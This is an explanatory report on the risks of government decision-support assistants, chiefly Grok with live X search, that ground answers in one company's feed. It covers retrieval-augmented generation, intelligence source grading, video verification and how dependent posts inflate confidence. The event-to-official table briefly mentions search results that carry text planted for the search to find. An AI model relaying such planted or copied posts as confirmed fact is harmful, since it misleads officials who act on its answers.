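# Epistemic risks of grounding decision-support AI in a single proprietary data feed

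## How posts on one platform become an answer for an official

A decision-support assistant is a program that officials question in ordinary language while they work out what to do. They might ask what happened at a border crossing overnight, or how a foreign public is reacting to a new tariff. Many of these assistants run a search before they answer. Some can search a feed, which is a continuous stream of posts or records that one company controls and that others read through its search tools or paid access. Relying on a single feed creates an epistemic risk, meaning that the official may end up with a false belief or with more confidence than the evidence supports. The answer will read just as smoothly even if the posts are wrong, slanted or missing.

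The most prominent case is Grok, a family of language models, and X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Elon Musk controls both. His rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI, the start-up behind Grok, in February 2026, which brought X and Grok into one company, as Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* reported. In October, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that the AI business, by then called SpaceXAI, would be renamed SpaceXSI. The edition of Grok for the US military is called Starshield AI.

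Federal agencies can buy Grok, and its sellers advertise its live access to X. No public evidence shows that any government assistant draws on X alone.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Training stops at some date, so a question about this morning gets a refusal or a guess. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets round this by giving the model something to read first. It works in four steps:

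1. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine scores the texts in some collection against each query. Keyword search scores them by shared words. Semantic search turns the query and every text into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and scores them by closeness.
3. The engine returns the few texts with the highest scores. These are the retrieved set.
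4. The system pastes the retrieved set into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes an answer, often with links to the texts it used.

For a question *q* and a collection *D*, the retrieved set *R* holds the *k* texts *d* in *D* with the highest score *s*(*q*, *d*), and the model produces an answer *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *q*, *R*). This probability depends on *D* only through *R*, so even a good text outside *R* has no effect on the answer unless the model learned the same thing in training.

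Patrick Lewis and colleagues gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and one of their experiments shows how much the model's answers depend on the collection. They took 82 public offices that had changed hands between two snapshots of Wikipedia, from 2016 and 2018, and asked the same model who held each, changing the snapshot between runs without retraining the model. When the snapshot matched the year in question, the model got about 70% right. With the wrong snapshot, it got 12% right for one year and 4% for the other.

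Engineers call it grounding when a model bases its answer on retrieved texts and not only on its training. Grounding helps reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts, though sellers tend to present it as a cure. But the retrieved text can itself be false, so a perfectly grounded answer can repeat a rumour word for word and cite it with a working link.

### From the event to the official

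When the collection consists of posts from a social platform, the RAG steps are in the middle of a longer chain that begins with an event and ends with an official reading a paragraph about it.

| Link | What happens | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | Something happens in front of some people and not others | Nobody there uses the platform, so no post exists |
| Post | A witness, or someone far away, writes about it | The poster is mistaken, lying, reusing old footage, or running one of several coordinated accounts that pose as independent people |
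| Platform | The company removes some posts and ranks the rest | Moderation or ranking hides the best account of the event, by accident or because the owner prefers it so |
| Search | The model writes queries and the tool returns a few posts | The queries miss what matters, or the retrieved set includes text that somebody planted for the search to find |
| Writing | The model condenses the retrieved set into an answer | It drops a doubt, merges two separate claims or adds a detail that no post contains |
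| Reading | The official reads the answer and acts on it | The official trusts it without the checking another source would get, a tendency known as automation bias |

Suppose a fuel depot burns at night outside a port. Three people film it, and one of them posts her clip immediately. By the time an official asks about the fire, forty accounts have repeated the clip, two more insist the fire was an accident, and another has posted footage of a different fire from years earlier. The search returns some of these posts, and the model writes a four-sentence answer, perhaps with "reportedly" in one sentence.

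Errors and omissions at an early step are hard to correct later. The search tool cannot return a post that the platform has removed, and the model cannot weigh a witness's account that the search tool did not return. The official could in principle correct many errors by opening the linked posts, but would still see only posts that had made it through the earlier steps. Intelligence analysts usually grade the source and the report separately, but no step in this process does that unless someone builds it in.

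### What Grok's search tools do

*X Search*, SpaceXSI's documentation page for outside developers (last updated 10 October 2026), describes how the commercial version of Grok gets posts from X. The government version may work differently.

A developer who switches the tool on does not write the searches. Grok does, and it also settles how many to run. It has four functions to choose from:

- keyword search, which accepts X's advanced search operators and sorts results by "Top" or "Latest";
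- semantic search, which looks for posts by meaning;
- user search, which finds accounts by name or description;
- thread fetch, which pulls in one post together with the posts above it and the replies below.

"Latest" sorts posts by time, while "Top" uses X's own ranking, which affects who gets heard. The model picks its own queries, so results vary from run to run, and two officials who ask the same question may get answers based on different posts. The raw output records every call by function name, but users may not see that record, depending on how the developer built the interface.

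The retrieved set is small. In one example, SpaceXSI limits Grok to a single account, a single month and two rounds of searching, and the model fetches 19 posts. A sample usage report after two searches shows 44 posts and 3 user profiles. The 44 may include repeats, since the company counts a post twice if two searches return it, and it also counts every post in a fetched thread. These examples aren't averages, but they suggest that an answer may draw on only a few dozen of the posts X holds on a subject. Pricing also encourages small retrievals. At $5 per thousand posts and $10 per thousand profiles, the sample would cost about 25 cents, before the charge for the text the model reads and writes. That matters little for one question but more for a workforce of millions, and the company advises customers to save money by giving the model less to fetch.

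Developers can restrict the search to as many as 20 accounts or exclude as many as 20, but not both in one request, and they can set a date range. An agency could use this to limit Grok's searches to twenty emergency services it already trusts. However, the account and date filters apply to keyword and semantic searches but not to thread fetches. If Grok opens the thread under a trusted fire service's post, it also retrieves the replies, whoever wrote them. Elsewhere on the same page, the company describes the exclusion filter as covering any use of the tool, so a developer who read only that line would expect more protection than the filter provides.

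For breaking news, a more important default is that Grok does not look at pictures or video in the posts it finds unless the developer turns those options on. Much of an eyewitness's information is in the footage, but by default the model reads only the caption. It could not detect, for example, snow on the ground in a video posted in July as footage of last night's explosion.

SpaceXSI's separate *Web Search* tool lets Grok search the open web and browse pages, and developers can restrict it to as many as five domains or exclude up to five. They can give Grok both Web Search and X Search, or either one. Web Search widens the range of publishers, although a narrow filter can undo that. The company's example of an allowed domain is Grokipedia, its AI-written encyclopedia. The basic example for X Search turns on only that tool. A developer therefore needs only a few lines of code to build an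 assistant that grounds its answers in X alone, and the people using it would not know this unless someone told them.

### What the Pentagon promised and what it launched

GenAI.mil is the portal for commercial AI models run by the US Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The War Department (2025) advertised Gemini's use of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and said that being "web-grounded against Google Search" would make its outputs reliable.

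Later that month the War Department announced that Grok would follow in early 2026. It said users would get "real-time global insights from the X platform", which it called a decisive information advantage. In its own announcement, xAI promised them "unique access" to those insights. Neither explained what it meant by "insights". The term might have referred to live searches by Grok like the ones above, a dashboard of trends, or something else.

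Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, months behind that schedule. The Department of War's launch release listed reasoning modes, customisable workspaces, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks", with market research and supply-chain management as example uses. It did not mention X or any kind of live search. Lopez's article for the Pentagon's news service, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, repeated the list of features without mentioning X. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* did not mention X access either, and xAI and SpaceX did not answer the outlet's requests for comment.

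Whether the Grok on GenAI.mil can search X live is not public. Some evidence suggests it can. SpaceXSI advertises real-time search across the web, X and news sources on a product page for government customers, and Carahsoft, a reseller, markets Grok to public agencies as "integrated with real-time data from X". But the product page is undated and doesn't mention GenAI.mil, and the reseller is describing the product in general.

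The security rules do not settle whether Grok on the portal can search X live. The department cleared all three assistants for Impact Level 5, the tier for sensitive but unclassified data. Live search from inside such a system is a concern because the query itself can reveal information. But Gemini has the same clearance and still has Google Search grounding, while ChatGPT Mil, which joined the portal on the same day as Grok, has what DefenseScoop's source at OpenAI called an "Offline Search capability", with content that can be refreshed. The portal therefore has both kinds of search. The department promoted X in December, so it probably would have mentioned the feature again in August if it had been ready, but its absence from a press release is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

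GenAI.mil as a whole draws on more than one source. Users can search their own uploaded documents and the web, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). In June 2026 the Department of War also began adding the contents of GAMECHANGER, its search engine for internal policy, starting with Gemini.

Gemini's link to Google Search deserves some of the same suspicion as Grok's link to X, because one company controls the index and the ranking, and an official cannot see what the index leaves out. But Google indexes pages that many separate publishers host and can correct, and a reader can reach those pages without Google. X hosts the posts, runs the accounts, sets the ranking and sells the search, and its parent company also makes Grok.

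### How many people use it

Adoption of the portal has been fast, though the published counts measure different things. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that, according to the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were using AI every day, compared with 80,000 AI users in December. "Every day" looks overstated, because the official figures CDO Magazine relayed in May were 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or roughly two a week for somebody who joined on the first day. The August release put the total at 1.7 million unique users, and in September *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly count above that total.

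All but the last of these counts predate Grok's arrival on the portal, and none of them separates Grok's users from Gemini's. Heavy use also doesn't imply heavy use of live search. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, cited a person familiar with uses at OpenAI, who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Summarising a contract doesn't require posts from X, so the risks of a feed apply to the smaller number of people who ask about events.

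Reuters found in May 2026 that civilian agencies were making little use of Grok, though cost was hardly an obstacle. The GSA (2025), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government, had struck a deal in September 2025 that offered Grok at $0.42 per agency for 18 months.

Grok also has a role in targeting, according to the government. In June 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief in a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre, with a sworn statement from the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story carried by Terra Daily, quotes from it. Stanley said Grok was already in use within Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme. He also said Maven's software had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. In that passage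 he credited Maven, not Grok. AFP added that in March the government had acknowledged it was still using Claude, a rival model from Anthropic, in the Iran war, so it is unclear how much Grok contributed during those four days. The government also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, since it was arguing against cutting the data centre's power.

Nothing in AFP's account connects Maven's use of Grok with posts from X. A language model can summarise sensor reports or draft documents without using posts from a social network. The statement is evidence that the military relies on Grok, but it is not evidence that Maven uses the X feed.

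### Why an official would want a live feed

People at the scene often post about an event before any authority has confirmed it, and sometimes before any authority knows about it. In the early hours of 2 May 2011, Sohaib Athar, an IT consultant in Abbottabad, Pakistan, complained on Twitter about a helicopter overhead. The helicopter was part of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, which President Obama announced hours later. Newspapers and official channels are slow partly because they check first, and an official with minutes to decide may reasonably want unchecked posts as well. In places with few reporters and a government that says little, posts may be the only source of information.

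The best measurements come from earthquakes, where seismographs provide an independent check. In *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (2010), Takeshi Sakaki, Makoto Okazaki and Yutaka Matsuo treated each person posting in Japan as a sensor. They trained a classifier to separate posts about current shaking from other posts that used the same words, then raised an alarm when it flagged enough posts close together. The system detected 96% of earthquakes at or above level 3 on the Japanese intensity scale and emailed alerts well before the meteorological agency's broadcast announcements.

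Such an alarm relies on several posts because a single one is poor evidence. If a third of these posts are false alarms and their errors are independent, the chance that five posts are all false is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. Five people in different towns who feel the floor move are independent sources, but if five accounts repeat one post, the same calculation makes them look more reliable than they are. An earthquake detector also counts every matching post it can get, whereas Grok reads a few dozen that it selects.

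For news in general, Twitter's speed advantage is smaller than its reputation suggests. *Can Twitter Replace Newswire for Breaking News?* (2013), by Saša Petrović and colleagues, compared Twitter with newswires and found that neither consistently led on major events. Twitter mostly added coverage of minor and local events that the wires never carried. For an official watching a remote district, that coverage may be more useful than a few minutes' lead, but it is also hardest to find a second source for these events.

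At the US Geological Survey, Paul Earle, Daniel Bowden and Michelle Guy ran a detector, cruder than the Japanese one, that watched for sudden jumps in the number of posts containing the word "earthquake". In *Twitter earthquake detection* (2011) they reported 48 detections around the world in five months, with only two false triggers. About three quarters of the detections came within two minutes of the earthquake, considerably faster than detection by instruments in regions with few seismographs. The survey's catalogue for the same months listed 5,175 earthquakes, most of which few people or none would have felt. The posts alone could not provide an accurate location or a magnitude, so the seismologists still needed their instruments.

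## How intelligence services grade sources and check posts

The seismologists could compare a burst of posts with a seismograph, but most of the events an official asks about leave no such reading, so somebody has to judge the report itself. Intelligence services have done this since the Second World War with the Admiralty system, a two-part grade that Britain's Naval Intelligence Division devised and NATO later adopted. A letter from A to F grades source reliability, based on the source's record and access. A number from 1 to 6 grades information credibility, based on how much confirmation the report has and how well it fits the other evidence.

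Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, copied out the definitions from NATO's 2003 standard for intelligence reports. Slightly shortened, they are:

| Letter | Label | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but some doubt remains in this case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally, and deserves some confidence |
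| D | Not usually reliable | Used before, and wrong more often than right |
| E | Unreliable | Used before, and deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Never used before |

| Number | Label | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The information certainly has a different origin from what is already on file |
| 2 | Probably true | Nobody can guarantee a separate origin, but earlier reports are plentiful and good enough to make it likely |
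| 3 | Possibly true | Little confirmation, but no conflict with how the target has behaved before |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports outright, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

A source is graded E only if it has a history of failure, and F if nobody has a history to judge it by. F is therefore not the lowest grade on its scale, and neither is 6.

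The grader is supposed to choose the letter for the source and the number for the information independently, because good sources pass on mistakes and habitual liars sometimes tell the truth. Suppose a trusted informant reports that a tank battalion has left its barracks, but a photograph from the same morning shows the tanks parked in rows. That report is an A5. A single overall grade would fall somewhere in the middle and hide the conflict, which is what an analyst most needs to know about.

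Separate scoring also keeps the source's record from being counted twice. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 3, and the source is four times as likely to report an attack when there is one as when there isn't. A report of an attack then raises the odds to 4 to 3, or about 57%. If the grader has already given the report a better number because the source is good, and the reader multiplies the odds by four again because of the letter, they become 16 to 3, or about 84%. Real grades don't include likelihood ratios, but double counting distorts the estimate in the same way.

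### Grading one post

Take the fuel depot fire again. At 02:14 an account called harbourlight_77, opened in March and unknown to the agency, posts a 14-second clip with the words "Drone just hit the fuel depot by the north quay". An analyst could grade it like this:

1. **Work out who the source is.** It is the person behind the account, if that person filmed the clip. If the clip came from a neighbour's chat group, the neighbour is the source and the account only passed it on.
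2. **Give the letter.** The agency has never used this account, so the letter is F. Anonymity is no reason for an E. A verification badge is no reason for a C either, since X sells badges with a subscription. The account's older posts might be: if a dozen of them named ships that the port's own log shows arriving that day, the analyst would have the start of a record.
3. **Split the post into claims.** This one contains two, that the depot is on fire and that a drone caused it.
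4. **Give the fire a number.** At 02:14 nothing contradicts it, so it is a 3 at most. Half an hour later a heat-sensing satellite records a hot spot at the depot. The satellite plainly did not get its information from harbourlight_77, and the fire becomes a 1.
5. **Give the drone a number.** Heat says nothing about the cause. If drones have struck other depots on this coast all month, the claim fits a pattern and rates a 3. If nobody has any history to compare it with, it rates a 6. Reliable earlier reports of a leaking pipe would push it towards a 4.

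So the post's claim about the fire gets an F1, and its claim about the drone might get an F3. If an assistant writes "a drone struck the depot, setting it on fire," it merges the two claims, and the satellite evidence for the fire seems to support the drone strike as well.

The forty accounts that repeated the clip can't raise a claim to grade 1, because the grader would have to be certain of a separate origin. Grade 2 is less secure because its definition lets the number of earlier reports make up for doubtful independence. That was reasonable when each report took a patrol or an informant some effort. Reposts take almost no effort, and a hurried grader could reach a 2 by counting them, even though how much a repeated claim should count depends on who copied whom.

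The wording of grades 3 to 5 is also dated. These grades are defined by how well a report fits the habits of an intelligence target, such as an enemy regiment, so they do not suit events like a harbour fire. For much of what an official might use a feed to find out, the grader has to stretch the definitions or fall back on a 6.

### Why X cannot have a grade of its own

A single reliability grade for all of X would not work, because X is a channel that many different sources use. The port's fire service posts there, and so do harbourlight_77 and somebody recycling footage from another war. Giving every post a C, for example, would rate the fire service too low and be meaningless for the others.

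The same applies to the assistant. "Grok reports a drone strike" identifies only the last system to relay the claim and omits anyone who might have seen a drone.

The main sourcing rule of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, requires each citation to identify the originator, author, producer or owner of the information and to let a reader retrieve the exact item. The rule's glossary lists both a tweet and a database as examples of a "source", and an analyst could read this as permission to cite the whole platform as one source. But a citation that said only "X" would not let a reader find the post.

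A channel still affects the evidence that comes through it, because its owner decides which posts to remove and which to rank first. Analysts should explain this when they describe how they collected the posts, so that readers know what may be missing. The owner's choices give no reason to believe or disbelieve a particular witness.

### What a finished intelligence product has to show

Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (January 2015), sets sourcing rules for the types of written analysis that agencies have put on a central list. A chat answer to a supply officer is almost certainly not on that list, but an analyst who bases a listed product on such an answer must follow the directive.

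Analysts must add an endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source, and the endnote should point to the most original source that has the information in usable form. For the depot fire, that means the first upload of the clip rather than a news site that embedded it or an assistant that summarised it.

The analyst also writes a source descriptor, a short account of anything that affects the quality of that one source. ODNI's list of factors includes the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age and completeness of the information, and possible denial and deception. Analysts may write their own descriptors for public material. One for the invented post might read: "Anonymous account, opened in March, no earlier use. Claims to be at the port. Motive unknown. The clip shows a fire but no drone." An official can read that in thirty seconds and learn far more from it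 than from "according to posts on X".

Finally, ODNI strongly encourages a source summary statement, which, unlike a list of links, assesses all the sources together. It should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the source base, which sources matter most to the main judgments, and where sources meaningfully support or contradict each other. For the depot, it might read: "A clip and a satellite detection both indicate a fire. The drone claim rests on one anonymous post. All the posts came from one platform, and we found nothing from the depot's staff."

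Two of the directive's other rules are relevant to live feeds. When a source can change or disappear, as an internet posting can, the agency has to keep a record of it for at least a year. When a crisis leaves no time for sourcing, the agency can issue a product without it but must reissue the product with sourcing within 30 days, by which time an official may already have acted on the first version.

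ODNI's *ICD 203*, the companion directive on analytic standards, bears more directly on the single-feed problem. Under it, analysis should draw on all available relevant information, and agencies should identify critical gaps and work to fill them. An analyst can start from one company's platform and still meet that standard, but not if they stop there when other relevant evidence is available.

Neither directive gave analysts instructions for citing a social media post or recording their use of an AI tool, as Pangea Research points out in an unofficial guide. Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 provides them. ODNI first issued it in 2017 and signed the current version on 2 December 2024. Federal News Network reported that the standard covers public and commercial data, including AI-based services. The checklist in the practitioner guide *ICS 206–01* has entries for the type of source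 (social media, for example), the metadata and the name of any AI tool. Babel Street, a software vendor, quotes sample descriptors from the standard. One records the prompt an analyst gave a generative AI tool, including a request for citations from *National Geographic*.

Recording the prompt is useful, but a live feed may return different posts for the same prompt an hour later. To trace the answer, a reader would need the posts originally retrieved. The one-year rule in ICD 206 arguably already requires an agency to keep those posts, at least where a listed product relies on them. ODNI may still make this explicit, because its open-source intelligence (OSINT) executive, Jason Barrett, told GovCIO Media & Research that the standard was "the first of several updates".

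Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, examines three tests that agencies have used: whether a product met tradecraft standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it affected a decision. He finds none of them perfect. A product can cite all its sources properly and still be wrong, though the citations give a reader some chance of finding out why.

### Checking a post or a video

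The grade for the depot fire went from 3 to 1 because someone looked for a satellite record. Open-source investigators have made such checks routine. Their most formal text is the *Berkeley Protocol*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced with the University of California, Berkeley. It is for people who may have to defend a video in court, so it puts great weight on authenticity and on chain of custody, the record of who has held a file and what they did to it. Fortuna (2025), in *Berkeley Protocol*, lays out its cycle in six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Posts disappear, sometimes within minutes and often because somebody wanted to hide what they showed, so preservation comes before verification.

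A careful copy of a post includes the web address, the page, the media file, the time of capture and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The investigator then looks for the original upload, usually by running still frames through a reverse image search and looking for earlier copies. This is the quickest way to expose old footage with a new caption. Next, the investigator checks whether the account has posted from this town and in this language before, and whether anything suggests that its owner was there that night.

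Establishing where and when a video was filmed takes more work. In July 2014, days after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, the Ukrainian interior ministry released a video of a Buk missile launcher on a lorry, apparently with a missile missing. Russia's defence ministry said the scene was in a town under Ukrainian control and cited a roadside billboard as proof. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, and volunteers working with it settled the dispute between the two governments by matching the billboard, overhead wires and surrounding buildings to a junction in Luhansk, which separatists held.

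BBC Africa Eye's *Anatomy of a Killing* (2018) shows how precisely investigators can date a video. The video showed soldiers shooting two women and two children, and Cameroon's government dismissed it as fake. The investigators matched the line of a mountain ridge to a spot near the village of Zelevet. Satellite images showed which buildings had stood there in which months. The investigators then used the soldiers' shadows as a sundial to narrow the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The post itself, from 2018, didn't help establish the place or date of filming. A platform records when a file was uploaded, not when it was filmed.

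Then the investigator looks for independent material, such as another camera angle, a satellite pass or a ship's track. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) describes checking movements against Flightradar24 and MarineTraffic, and weapons in footage against the Open Source Munitions Portal, but stresses that OSINT is "less about the tools and more about the methodology". The warning applies well to a search assistant, a powerful tool with very little of the methodology built in.

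Going by SpaceXSI's developer documentation, a basic assistant with X Search compares with an investigator roughly as follows:

| Step | What the assistant does by default | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve a copy | Skips it, and at best gives a link | Store every retrieved post with the answer |
| Find the original upload | Skips it unless the model decides to look | Search earlier dates for the same caption. X Search has no function for looking up an image |
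| Identify the uploader | Usually sees a name and a post | Look up the account and search its older posts |
| Establish the place | Reads any place name in the text | Examine the pictures, if the developer turns that on, and compare them with maps from another tool |
| Establish the time | Reads the time of posting | Compare shadows, weather and damage with outside records |
| Look for independent material | Searches for more posts on the subject | Search other publishers and data sources, and check who copied whom |

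The middle column could be longer. Capability is no longer the main obstacle, at least for finding a place. In *Have LLMs Finally Mastered Geolocation?* (2025), Bellingcat asked 20 models to locate unpublished travel photographs, and OpenAI's best models did better than Google Lens, the image-search tool many investigators would have used. Models have improved a great deal since. But Grok can't recognise a street in a video its developer hasn't let it see, and a model with five seconds to answer a question about last night has little time for checks such as measuring shadows.

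An assistant may also do part of a step and give the impression that it did all of it. It can cite six posts about the fire and describe the fire as "widely reported" without checking any of them. An investigator would know that each post still needed checking, but the official may take the six links as confirmation.

### How well the grades work

The Admiralty system has performed poorly in experiments, mostly because people don't rate reliability and accuracy separately. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a 1968 study by James Baker and two colleagues of intelligence reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and nearly three quarters were B2.

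If the number nearly always follows from the letter, it adds almost no information. Some of the matching may have been legitimate, because good sources tend to send good information and because training scenarios rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceitful messages, as Ringel, Baker and colleagues noted in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (1969). Still, so many B2s look like habit. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), called B2 an "accountability sweet spot" because graders can use it to recommend a report without committing themselves to much.

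In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' answers 49% of the time on the number, but much less often on the letter. A flow chart of simple questions made them neither faster nor more accurate. Ringel and colleagues concluded that intelligence staff in the field had no time for the scheme, even with the chart, and favoured asking directly for the probability that a report was true.

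Samet then studied how 37 army captains near the end of their intelligence training interpreted the grades. He excluded another 12 who completed both sessions because their answers were incoherent, so the results may make the system look better than it is. In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had erased half of a report's grade. Given the letter, they judged how likely each of the six numbers was. Someone who took the official doctrine literally would call all six equally likely, and 10 of the 37 did. The other 27 expected the number to match the letter.

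The captains' answers for the letter F matter most for a feed, because almost every account there is new to the agency. F is supposed to be neutral. Samet scaled the captains' estimates to add up to 100%, which gave an F report a 27% chance of carrying a 6, a reasonable figure, but also a 21% chance of a 5 and only a 9% chance of a 1. They were treating an unknown source as a bad one, which on a feed could lead an analyst to discount the only eyewitness.

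In another task the captains put a probability on reports with each pair of grades. Some of the averages were:

| Grade | Average probability that the report is true |
| --- | --- |
| A1 | 96% |
| B2 | 81% |
| E1 | 75% |
| A3 | 74% |
| A5 | 38% |
| E5 | 14% |

Two steps down in the letter lowered the average estimated chance of truth about as much as one step down in the number, so confirmation mattered roughly twice as much as reputation. That is encouraging for unknown accounts, because an analyst can still seek confirmation of what they post. But individual judgments varied widely. One captain took "fairly reliable" on its own to mean a 40% chance of truth, while another took it to mean 80%. Samet left F and 6 out of this task because he held that they could not be assigned a probability, so his table has no figure for the grades that posts from strangers most often deserve.

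Afterwards, 24 of the 37 people being trained on the two-scale system admitted that they could not judge the source and the information separately.

Half a century later, Mandel and colleagues ran two small experiments, one with 25 professional analysts and one with 27, on 72 cases that covered the combinations of letter and number. They reported that analysts agreed less with one another, and less with their own earlier answers, when the two grades conflicted, as in A5 or E1. The evidence that analysts agreed less with their own earlier answers is weak, because it depended on a scoring rule that favours extreme judgments and largely disappears under a different rule. The analysts also placed "cannot be judged" between the favourable and unfavourable grades, which is about where it belongs and is more reassuring than Samet's result.

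The experiments show that people assign and read grades inconsistently, but they didn't compare graded reports with the ungraded ones that most assistants supply. They therefore don't show that an official would be better off without grades. An official who saw even a sloppy F3 could tell that nobody knows who posted the clip. Software can easily attach a grade to a post, and the repository *Admiralty Scale* already holds the grades as machine-readable tags, but deciding which tag to attach is hard.

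Language models could in principle do that, and two tests give some idea of how they judge sources without special instructions. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages that disagreed on contested questions. How closely a page matched the question influenced the models most. They largely ignored features that people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. A post that closely matched the official's question would have the same advantage, whoever wrote it.

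*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, tested how nine models rate the credibility of news outlets. The models agreed with each other more than with human experts, and their ratings shifted to match a partisan role when the researchers assigned one. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, which is equivalent to giving it an F, while smaller ones made more errors. Current models are much stronger than any in these two studies. But a model can learn a news outlet's reputation in training, and harbourlight_77 has no reputation to learn. A better model could read the account's old posts and check them against the port's log if its developer gave it the log and enough time.

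## When many posts count as one source

An agency that knows nothing about harbourlight_77 has to look elsewhere for confirmation of the drone strike, and on a feed that usually means more posts. How much those posts add to the evidence depends on where they came from.

Suppose an official gives the drone claim a 10% probability before reading anything, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a post making the claim is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. That is weak evidence, which seems fair for a stranger. Bayes' rule tells the official to multiply the odds by two. After one post they are 2 to 9, or about 18%. After ten independent posts they are

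(1/9) × 2¹⁰ = 1024/9 ≈ 114 to 1,

or about 99%.

Posts are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one person's post doesn't change the chance that another person posts. Copies are not independent. If nine accounts would have repeated the first post whether or not a drone existed, each copy multiplies the odds by one, so the official's estimate should stay at 18%.

Most sets of ten posts fall somewhere between these extremes:

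| Independent sources behind the ten posts | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 99% |

The official sees ten posts in every row.

Sources can also depend on each other without copying. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends who both predict a storm after reading a forecast. Forecasts are right 80% of the time, and each friend reports a forecast correctly 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, the first friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm to 68%. The second friend's prediction raises it to 82% if they read different forecasts, but only to 76% if they read the same one. The second prediction still helps when they share a forecast, because it makes it more likely that the first friend reported the forecast correctly. But no number of friends reading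 the same forecast could raise the probability above 80%, because the forecast is right only 80% of the time.

People are bad at allowing for dependence between sources. Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which people overlooked the redundancy when sources shared evidence, though people seem to cope better when sources share a background, such as the same training. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) found that participants trusted agreeing sources less after learning that the sources shared a background. They also found that the first report of an unlikely claim reduced trust in whoever made it, and that further reports restored that trust. On a feed, copies of a post could likewise restore trust in a dubious first poster if a reader takes them for separate reports.

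### The ceiling on a single channel

Even if nobody copied anybody, the ten posts still reached the official through one company's platform and one search tool, and that channel will sometimes show agreement on a false claim. Its ranking might favour one version of events, many people might make the same honest mistake about an old clip, or a single operator might be running the accounts.

Let *A* be the agreement that the official sees and *H* the claim. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by

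P(*A* | *H*) / P(*A* | not *H*).

The numerator of this fraction cannot exceed 1. If the channel would show the same agreement 2% of the time when the claim is false, the denominator is 0.02 and the fraction is at most 50. The odds on the 10% claim can then rise from 1:9 to at most 50:9, a probability of about 85%. More posts raise this limit only if they make such agreement less likely when the claim is false.

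A second channel with the same 2% rate helps a great deal if the two fail independently. Both then show false agreement only 0.04% of the time, so the odds can rise by a factor of 2,500. If the two channels fail together 1% of the time, the maximum factor is only 100. The starting probability matters too:

| Probability at the start | One channel | Two channels that fail together 1% of the time | Two channels that fail independently |
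| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 34% | 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 85% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 98% | 99% | 99.96% |

One channel may be enough for a claim that was already as likely as not, but it isn't enough for a surprising one, which officials are more likely to ask about.

The 2% and 1% behind these limits are invented, and the real rates must vary by subject. A false report of an earthquake in Tokyo would be hard to sustain, while a false account of a battle might not be. The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same however many posts agree, and that a true claim would always produce the agreement. The second assumption is generous, because if a true claim produced the agreement only half the time, the 85% would drop to 74%. The ceiling applies only to evidence from agreement, so an official who matches the quay in the clip to a satellite image has a different kind of evidence and can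 be more than 85% confident.

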